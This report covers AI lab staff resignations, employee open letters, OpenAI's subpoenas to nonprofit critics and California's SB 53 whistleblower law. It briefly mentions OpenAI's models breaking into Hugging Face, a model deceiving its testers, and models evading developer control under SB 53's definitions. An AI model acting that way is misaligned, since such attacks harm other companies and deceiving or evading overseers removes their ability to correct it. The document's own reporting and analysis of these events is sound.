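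### Were any of them gagged?

None of the six is reported to have said that an employer forbade their warning. Leike is the clearest example of someone who lost an argument. Robinson thought everyone was too busy to have the argument properly. Hitzig believed that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she cared about. Coxon and Chughtai objected to a race between companies, which no manager at either of their labs could have ended alone. Sharma gave too little detail to tell whether his reasons resembled any of these.

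Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who left Google DeepMind over its military work, did describe a restraint on their speech. A new contract would have resolved that complaint, but it would have done very little for Robinson, who wanted a different safety culture.

Some restraints may have existed without being reported, because until 2024 someone who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement couldn't safely mention it. Ordinary confidentiality rules may also be one reason these warnings contain so much opinion and so little new information. Readers can judge Robinson's reasoning about trial and error, but they can't see the internal records that might strengthen or weaken it.

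### Does resigning do more good than staying?

Coxon ended his thread by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent model by reinforcement learning before they properly understood how it thinks, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He urged them to use the moment to demand different conditions rather than simply telling them to resign, although he had decided to leave the industry altogether.

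People who stay often reason that someone less careful would take their place. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) describes this reasoning as a trap for the companies too, because each believes that if it stopped, the most advanced AI would be left to whoever worries about it least. In her reading, Coxon resigned after deciding that this reasoning wasn't good enough, while Hubinger, who replied, decided that it was.

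The argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so if Anthropic couldn't replace him well, his absence would slow it slightly, which is what he wanted. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may go on building at the same speed with fewer people checking the results. Leike, a safety researcher, said leaving OpenAI was "one of the hardest things I have ever done" because learning to control AI systems much smarter than people was so urgent, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*.

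Departures can also make it harder for the remaining staff to win arguments. Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, said when she resigned that the culture had changed since many important colleagues left. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she thought she could do more for safety from outside. If each resignation gives the rest fewer allies, people may leave one by one even though they would have had more influence as a group.

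But staying helps only if someone inside can change what the company does. Robinson had more standing than most employees because he had drafted the rules. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. He concluded that the pressure had to come from outside. Chughtai also chose to work outside a lab, and is now at BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety.

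Someone who leaves can speak more freely and no longer depends on the employer for a salary, but loses inside knowledge of what the company does next. Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic's models was current in September 2026 but will be out of date within months. Hubinger will still see new models and test results, though the company can decide how much of this he may share.

The events after Coxon's post are the best evidence that resigning can work. Within a week Amodei had published his essay on slowing down, and Altman and Hassabis had endorsed it. Hindustan Times credits Coxon with igniting worries that had been building for years. But Amodei had warned about these dangers long before, and the attack on Hugging Face had already frightened many people in the industry, so nobody can say how much of the response Coxon caused.

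His warning also relied partly on colleagues who had stayed. Hubinger and another senior colleague were still working at Anthropic when they confirmed his account of what people there thought, which gave readers reason to believe it. Without their replies, his resignation would have been easier to dismiss as one young man's opinion, though the replies might have attracted little notice if nobody had resigned.

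The public record probably makes staying at a lab look less useful than it is, because a researcher who persuades her managers to delay a dangerous launch may not be allowed to tell anyone, while a resignation announced on X is public. But the record also leaves out employees who stay for years and change nothing, and who may go on believing that their influence is about to matter.

| Name | Employer | Date of public announcement | Main claim | Stated restraint |
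|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Products had come before safety | None reported |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | 9 February 2026 | The world is in peril, and values are hard to act on | None reported |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | 11 February 2026 | Advertising could lead ChatGPT to manipulate users | None reported |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, previously OpenAI | 8 September 2026 | Both companies are racing towards AI that could kill everyone | None reported; he says he revealed no secrets |
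| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | 14 September 2026 | AI is advancing faster than the ability to align it | None reported |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | 3 October 2026 | Trial and error guarantees failures, which are growing | None reported |

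## Open letters signed by people who still work at the labs

Jacob Coxon had publicly warned about AI before his thread in September 2026. In July, while he still worked at Anthropic, he signed a statement asking the U.S. government to help prepare for a possible slowdown. Hundreds of his colleagues also signed it, including the chief executive, as did people at OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most signers gave their names. These signatures are evidence against the view that AI companies generally silence their staff.

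### The request in *Pacing the Frontier*

The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, the week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They thought society might need to "buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So they asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. Such tools might include a way to check that a rival has really paused a training run.

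The signers didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this narrow request let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether to intervene now. He approves of the compromise, but also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, a research group that warns about superintelligence, who thought the signers were "softpedaling" when they opened by saying that a good future "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would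 immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

The signers also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

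### Who signed and who gave a name

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on the day it appeared and counted 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total later rose to 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. One signer, an OpenAI employee known online as "roon", was listed under that nickname. He said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought the nickname was "cooler".

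| Company | Signers on 28 July | Estimated share of staff | Signers who withheld their names | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | About a quarter | Endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | About a sixth | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | About a third | No immediate comment |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | About a sixth | Declined to comment |

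The shares of staff who signed are rough estimates. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, divided slightly later counts of signers by the number of employees he found on LinkedIn, using a figure for DeepMind in place of Google. The other signers worked at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, or at other large ones such as Microsoft and Amazon. thezvi noticed that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

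Some of the most senior people in the industry signed, including Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, also signed.

### Signing what the employer supports

Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed out that its chief executive had signed it. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools needed to do so. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had also helped to shape the wording.

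The signatures from these two companies, about three-quarters of the total, are therefore weak evidence that staff can dissent. An OpenAI employee who signed was publicly agreeing with OpenAI, so she had little reason to fear her managers. She may have been sincere, and her signature still gave Washington some evidence of what people inside the labs believe.

The size of the list also protected signers. A manager who wanted to punish a junior engineer for signing would have had to explain why Pachocki kept his job. Staff may have felt some pressure to join their bosses, but it can't have been very strong, since about nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign.

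OpenAI's staff had been far more cautious two years earlier. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 withheld their names, whereas more than 250 signed *Pacing the Frontier* openly. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to cancel vested equity less than two weeks before the 2024 letter, so staff may not yet have trusted the withdrawal. But Right to Warn also criticised the companies' own contracts, and no company had helped write it.

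The personal comments are better evidence of free speech than the signatures. OpenAI had endorsed tools for a future slowdown, and Carroll went well beyond that by raising the possibility of an indefinite ban. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race". Both gave their names and their employer. But neither accused OpenAI of wrongdoing, and the organisers published the comments as personal views.

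Meta is a better test than OpenAI or Anthropic of whether staff will publicly disagree with their employer, because its chief executive was taking the opposite view to the letter's. On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg said rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zuckerberg also told The New York Times that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". About 50 Meta employees still signed by name, including software engineers and product managers without a chief scientist's standing. They disagreed publicly with their employer, though on a fairly general question, and they were a very small part of Meta's workforce.

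The statement also put little blame on the companies. Its signers attributed the speed of AI development to competition, which no single company controls, and asked a government to act. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the labs' leaders "could just stop". That is too simple if less careful labs would just overtake one that stopped. Still, an employee who agreed with Sinofsky about her own company could not have said so by signing the statement.

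### The letter on California's SB 1047

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement in September 2024 supporting SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. They wrote that these models "may soon pose severe risks". The bill would have bound the labs directly, and it included protections for staff who speak up about a model's risks. It had passed both houses of the legislature and was waiting for Governor Gavin Newsom's decision.

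Anthropic's staff went somewhat further than their company. Fortune (2024) reports that Anthropic had helped secure amendments that would punish a developer only if its model harmed the public. The company wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs and that the state should have some framework for regulating AI, but it declined to explicitly support or oppose the bill.

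Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month. The letter had perhaps a tenth as many signers as *Pacing the Frontier*, even counting former employees. Fear of an employer could explain part of the difference, but so could the letters' subjects. Someone worried about AI can still think a particular bill is badly drafted, and by July 2026 a lab's models had attacked another company.

### The letter on military use

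In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking their own leaders to reject the use of their companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models without some of the limits that Anthropic insisted on, and Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

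The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that the other would give in. This could work, they wrote, "if none of us know where the others stand". An open letter was a sensible answer because it showed staff at each company what staff at the other were willing to oppose.

The organisers checked signatures but let people stay anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* explains that signers had to prove they had a Google or OpenAI email address. This stops outsiders from signing as invented employees, but signers must trust the organisers with their identities.

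Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signers early on, almost 400 of them from Google. Roughly half of the signers had given their names, compared with about three-quarters on *Pacing the Frontier*.

The two letters drew on different mixtures of companies, so it is fairer to compare only the Google signers of each. On the military letter, about 43% of them were anonymous if every OpenAI signer was, and about 57% if no OpenAI signer was. On *Pacing the Frontier*, about 36% of Google signers were anonymous. Google's staff therefore seem to have hidden their names more often when opposing a deal their employer was considering, but the difference may be small. Even on the lowest estimate, well over 150 Google employees signed the military letter openly.

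They had some reason to think they would be heard. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google let the contract expire and published principles for its use of AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had also spoken in support of Anthropic's position. The Decoder reports that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to him separately to ask for the same limits.

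OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon. By 4 March the joint letter had 957 signers, according to the South Korean newspaper report *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (김, 2026). The report also says that OpenAI added a ban on domestic surveillance to its policy after people objected that the Pentagon could use its models to watch civilians. The staff letter may have contributed to that change, though the company also faced public pressure.

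The protest at Google failed. Alex Turner, who campaigned against the deal from inside the company, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner) that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't cave, and that it then quietly signed. Google's staff had been able to object publicly and in large numbers, so for most of them the problem was a lack of influence rather than a lack of speech.

In late 2025, Amazon employees warned their chief executive, Andy Jassy, in an open letter that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the planet. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the letter was published with over 1,000 signatures, all of them anonymous. This fits the idea that people hide their names when they criticise their own boss, but the organisers may have left out every name, including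 those of people willing to be named.

### Signers who later left

Several people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name were no longer at their companies three months later. OpenAI dismissed three of them, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, about two months after they signed. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and no published evidence links any of the dismissals to the statement.

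The overlap is also less suspicious than it looks, because safety researchers were especially likely to sign and their work was more likely to involve contact with outside assessors, which became part of the dispute. The three dismissed researchers make up less than 1% of the OpenAI employees who signed. To find out whether signing made dismissal more likely, one would need to know how many similar researchers didn't sign and what share of them OpenAI dismissed.

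Coxon, Bilal Chughtai and David Robinson also signed, and resigned within about ten weeks. The statements they wrote on leaving were stronger than the one they had signed. In July, Coxon asked for tools that would let the whole industry slow down, and by September he was criticising his own employers. He may have become more worried, or felt freer to speak once he had left, though he hasn't complained of any restraint.

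Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name while they worked at Google DeepMind. They say their contracts forbade them to criticise Google. Those contracts were presumably already in force in July, but the letter did not criticise Google, so the clause gave the company little ground to object. Kirsch could ask the U.S. government to help pace the entire industry, but he would have risked a legal claim if he had written that Google's own oversight was too weak.

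## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Campaigners who have never worked at an AI company have no employment contract it can enforce and no equity to lose. But in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It could do this because it was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, one of its early donors, and either side in a lawsuit can issue subpoenas.

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. In an American civil case, lawyers can usually issue one without a judge first approving its contents, and they can send it to someone who isn't a party to the case. There are good reasons for this. If a company suspects that its opponent is secretly funding a campaign against it, the campaigners may hold the best records of the payments. A recipient can object in writing, and the sender then has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The recipient can also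 ask the judge to cancel it, but can't safely ignore it, because a court can punish people who do.

### OpenAI's dispute with Musk

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. It wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Musk sued, claiming that OpenAI had tricked him into donating $38 million by promising to remain a nonprofit, according to Law360's news list for the case, *Musk v. Altman et al*. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report that in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring but offered an early trial.

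The next month OpenAI countersued. OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of trying to damage it through press attacks, "harassing legal claims" and "a sham bid" for its assets. TRT World's *Musk seeks to block OpenAI from accessing Meta docs in legal fight* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that Musk had tried to recruit Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to the $97.4 billion bid, which Zuckerberg didn't join. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that the judge let the counterclaims go ahead in August. OpenAI therefore had a real legal reason to look for people who had helped Musk.

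Musk was one of many opponents of the restructuring. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI argued against the petition publicly, which required no subpoena. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company told Bonta that it valued the voice of civic leaders but that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

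### The nine requests to Encode

Encode, which later helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, had three full-time employees in 2025. It had worked on SB 53, California's transparency law for AI companies, while the legislature was debating it. It had also filed an amicus brief (an argument submitted by an outsider to the case) that supported some of Musk's points in his lawsuit.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and one to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought the papers to Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

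After Calvin described this on X in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of requests. The blogger thezvi quotes it in full in *OpenAI #15*. His commentary is openly hostile to OpenAI, but the wording of the requests comes from the company.

| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of any part Musk played in founding Encode | Musk |
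| 2 | Records of any coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute (another nonprofit critic) in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, a competitor and another critic |
| 3 | All communications with the same people and groups about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, a competitor and another critic |
| 4 | Records of any actual or possible donation, loan or investment from Musk | Musk's funding |
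| 5 | Documents showing every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates | Funding from anyone |
| 6 | All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, or changes to them | The restructuring, including messages to other critics |
| 7 | All documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI, including any involvement by Musk | Legislation |
| 8 | Records of any part Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI about its restructuring | Musk and a critics' campaign |
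| 9 | All documents and communications about the February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Takeover bids |

Most of the nine requests fit OpenAI's stated purpose of finding out whether Musk was behind Encode, but requests 5, 6 and 7 go much further. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. None of the requests mentions those groups, but the seventh would cover any message to them about SB 53.

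### Tyler Johnston and the Midas Project

On 19 August a process server came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma to deliver legal papers. Johnston was travelling in California, so his roommate texted him. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, published by The Verge, that Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the Midas Project, the watchdog group he founded and where he is the only employee.

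The Midas Project had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page account of how the company had changed, and organised the open letter mentioned in request 8, which gained more than 10,000 signatures. Unlike Encode, it had not filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

Johnston's subpoena resembled Calvin's, with four main groups of demands:

- **Musk and Meta:** several requests about possible links with them.
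- **Other funding:** all the Midas Project's sources of money, including how much each donor gave and when.
- **Restructuring:** every document about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to them.
- **Investors:** documents about possible for-profit investment in OpenAI or its affiliates.

The subpoena didn't mention SB 53, as Kwon pointed out. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk, and that the group's public tax return showed it had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year.

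Johnston objected more to the third demand. He wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked for what was "practically speaking" a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. In a later interview quoted by Landymore in Futurism, he said, without that qualification, that OpenAI was "asking for every former employee we had spoken to". His first description is more accurate, because OpenAI asked for every message about its structure rather than a list of names. Those messages would have revealed many names, including those of former employees who had spoken in confidence for *The OpenAI Files*.

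Other groups described similar demands. The San Francisco Foundation said OpenAI wanted everything it had about the company's structure, although the foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to answer requests about the California bills SB 1047 and AB 501. AB 501 might have stopped OpenAI's restructuring.

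### Kwon's defence

Kwon argued that Encode had chosen to enter the lawsuit. He said it was one of the first outside groups to support Musk, it hadn't fully disclosed its funding, and a safety organisation siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He also said that the Midas Project and other groups had run campaigns backing Musk's position, and that some of them had only recently formed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors.

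Kwon also answered specific complaints. He said that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual delivery company, that sheriff's deputies often do this work part-time, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He called the demand for "all" documents about SB 53 standard language, which the two sides' lawyers then negotiate down. He also said OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules.

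His point about the deputy is persuasive. A dinnertime visit from an officer is frightening, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone.

His explanation of the SB 53 request is much weaker. Lawyers do often start with broad requests, but in request 8 OpenAI's lawyers asked only about Musk's part in the open letter. They could have limited request 7 in the same way, but it mentions Musk's involvement only as one example of what they wanted. OpenAI also had its own interest in the bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes a letter in which OpenAI urged the governor's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European agreements.

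Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed Kwon's claim that the subpoenas were routine. He wrote that filing an amicus brief doesn't make an outsider a party to the case, and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing one. Encode's brief already included information about its funding. By his count, three of the other groups had filed no brief, but all had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of these groups on a letter opposing the restructuring, so he isn't neutral. He accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a right to relevant information about harassment by Musk, as long as its requests were well founded and narrow.

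### Joshua Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's thread the day it appeared. He wrote that the situation "doesn't seem great", acknowledged that saying so might risk his career, and warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He said these were his own views and took no position on SB 53.

Achiam compared the episode with the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which he called the company's most significant crisis so far. He had found it reassuring that OpenAI corrected that mistake, and he praised Daniel Kokotajlo's courage. In the subpoena dispute, by contrast, Kwon defended OpenAI's actions.

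Kwon had also written that staff were free to disagree with OpenAI about regulation. Achiam criticised the company publicly, but he thought doing so might end his career. He was criticising its treatment of opponents, a more sensitive subject than the merits of a bill.

### What the courts decided

No judge appears to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. Encode sent OpenAI a written objection, and Calvin said he never heard back. According to Kwon, Calvin's lawyer said some of the documents didn't exist and refused to hand over others. By October 2025 the period for collecting evidence had closed, and Kwon wrote that the matter was over.

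A court restricted a related part of OpenAI's investigation. In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI wanted. (Discovery is the stage when each side collects evidence.) *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery about the bid and Meta's part in it for the time being.

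Calvin cited the court's criticism in his own defence, and it gives him some support because it suggests that OpenAI was overreaching in the case generally. But the order concerned the bid and Meta, so it casts doubt mainly on request 9 and parts of requests 2 and 3. It didn't settle whether OpenAI could ask about SB 53, and OpenAI had served Calvin before the judge issued it.

OpenAI completed its restructuring anyway. It announced the change in October 2025, with the nonprofit still in control and Microsoft holding 27%, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. By May 2026 OpenAI had also beaten Musk at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), though that doesn't show that the nonprofits had anything relevant to hand over.

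### What the subpoenas cost

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin said this saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A bill of $20,000 would have been more than a quarter of the Midas Project's annual income. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that asking a court to cancel a subpoena could cost as much as complying with it. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

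Johnston also tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, and every insurer turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. This may be the most lasting harm, because a group without insurance has to be more careful about what it publishes on anyone, not only OpenAI. Neither man said how much staff time the subpoenas took, but in a group with one employee, all other work stops while that person deals with a subpoena.

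### Ordinary discovery or intimidation?

OpenAI probably did suspect Musk of supporting its critics. He had sued the company and tried to buy it, and six of the nine requests to Encode concern him, his possible allies or a takeover. OpenAI continued to pursue him after the argument with the nonprofits died down. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kwon asked two attorneys general to investigate Musk's efforts to block the restructuring.

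But suspicion of Musk doesn't explain why OpenAI needed every message about SB 53, or every donor to a group with an income below $75,000. The requests were also more burdensome because they came while legislators were still debating the bill and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were considering OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI's failure to answer Encode's objection can support either side. If OpenAI had urgently needed the documents, it would have asked the judge to enforce the subpoena. It may instead have wanted to worry its critics, which the subpoena had already done. But it might also have accepted the denials about Musk, or concluded that the judge would refuse to enforce the subpoena.

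Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases, but he suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. That is plausible, especially since Altman said he hadn't known about the equity clause in the exit agreements either. If it's right, OpenAI's leaders didn't plan to intimidate anyone. But Kwon then looked at the requests and defended them, so by October the company had endorsed them.

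On this evidence, the requests were much broader than OpenAI's stated reason required, and they put pressure on small groups. There is no proof that anyone at OpenAI intended that pressure.

The subpoenas didn't silence Calvin or Johnston. Calvin waited until October to tell the full story, but he says he did so to keep attention on SB 53 until the governor had signed it. Johnston said the attempt hadn't worked on him, though it might have if he had been "a bit more easily intimidated". Their sources are the people most likely to go quiet. A former OpenAI employee who hears that the company has demanded a watchdog's messages may decide not to write to the watchdog, even if the watchdog never hands anything over.

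### The campaign against Alex Bores

AI companies and their investors also spend money to defeat politicians who want to regulate them. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm a16z. In 2026 it opposed Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's AI transparency law. The PAC says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

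A week before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him, and Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that by the end, Leading the Future had spent over $8 million, and super PACs that favour AI safety had spent well over twice as much.

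Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* puts the result at about 39% to 34%. The advertisements may have hurt him, but Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Some people thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known.

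Opposing a candidate is different from silencing a critic. Bores was asking voters for power, so his opponents were entitled to argue against giving it to him, even in unfair advertisements. He could answer in public, and he didn't have to give Leading the Future his private messages. Calvin received a subpoena, which a court could punish him for defying no matter how few people agreed with OpenAI.

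Campaign spending could still have a chilling effect on other legislators, as Bores warned it would. Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. Transformer compares the group's approach to that of a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, partly to make an example of him. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill may well notice the $8 million. But she would also see that Bores's allies spent more than his opponents, and a legislator who dislikes AI regulation might likewise worry about Anthropic's money. Lasher told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

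## Whistleblower laws and official inquiries

SB 53, the California bill that OpenAI asked about in its subpoena to Encode, became law in September 2025. A California State Assembly analysis lists Encode among the bill's sponsors and Anthropic among its supporters. The law requires AI companies to publish safety documents. It also protects some employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has done anything illegal, a situation that many older whistleblower laws do not cover.

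### Dangers that break no law

Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of legal violations, a limit that the Right to Warn letter criticized in 2024. A researcher who thinks her company's next model will deceive its testers may have no violation to report.

California's general whistleblower law has the same limit. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but not those who report dangers to public health or safety that break no law. New York's law covers such dangers, even if only one person is at risk. California's law also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models.

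In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to study AI policy. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out the following June. As an example of the gap in whistleblower protection, they described a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy, which is clearly risky but may break no law. They suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report risks in good faith, an idea they took from cybersecurity. They deliberately didn't discuss how such protection would work alongside non-disclosure agreements, a large omission given how OpenAI had used its contracts.

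One good reason to protect only reports of illegal conduct is that a court can decide whether a company broke a law, while engineers at an AI company often disagree about risk. If the law protected every such disagreement, a manager might be afraid to dismiss a poor engineer who had once called a product dangerous. A law that also protects warnings about lawful dangers therefore needs some other limit, such as on who may report, how serious the danger must be, or who may receive the report.

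### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. At those companies, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they are a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.

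It isn't clear how many people that includes. A court might decide that it covers only a few members of the safety team. But LawAI points out that the theft of a model can count as a critical safety incident, so a court might also include everyone who works on information security. An engineer who discovers a danger while making a model faster can't be sure in advance whether they are covered.

The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

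- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a Google employee in California who shared Sofia Liguori's objections to the Pentagon contract couldn't use this part of the law unless she thought the Pentagon was doing something illegal.

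LawAI worries that the threshold will deter people. A researcher has to judge how much harm a new kind of system might do before it has done any, and the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. She has some room for error, though, because she needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large company that ignores its own safety policy, as in the example in the California experts' report, is therefore now breaking the law. LawAI thinks that any employee can report such a violation under the state's older whistleblower law, including those who are not covered employees. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it,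 provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law protects a covered employee who takes her concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect her if she tells a reporter or an outside assessor such as METR. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter, though a director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

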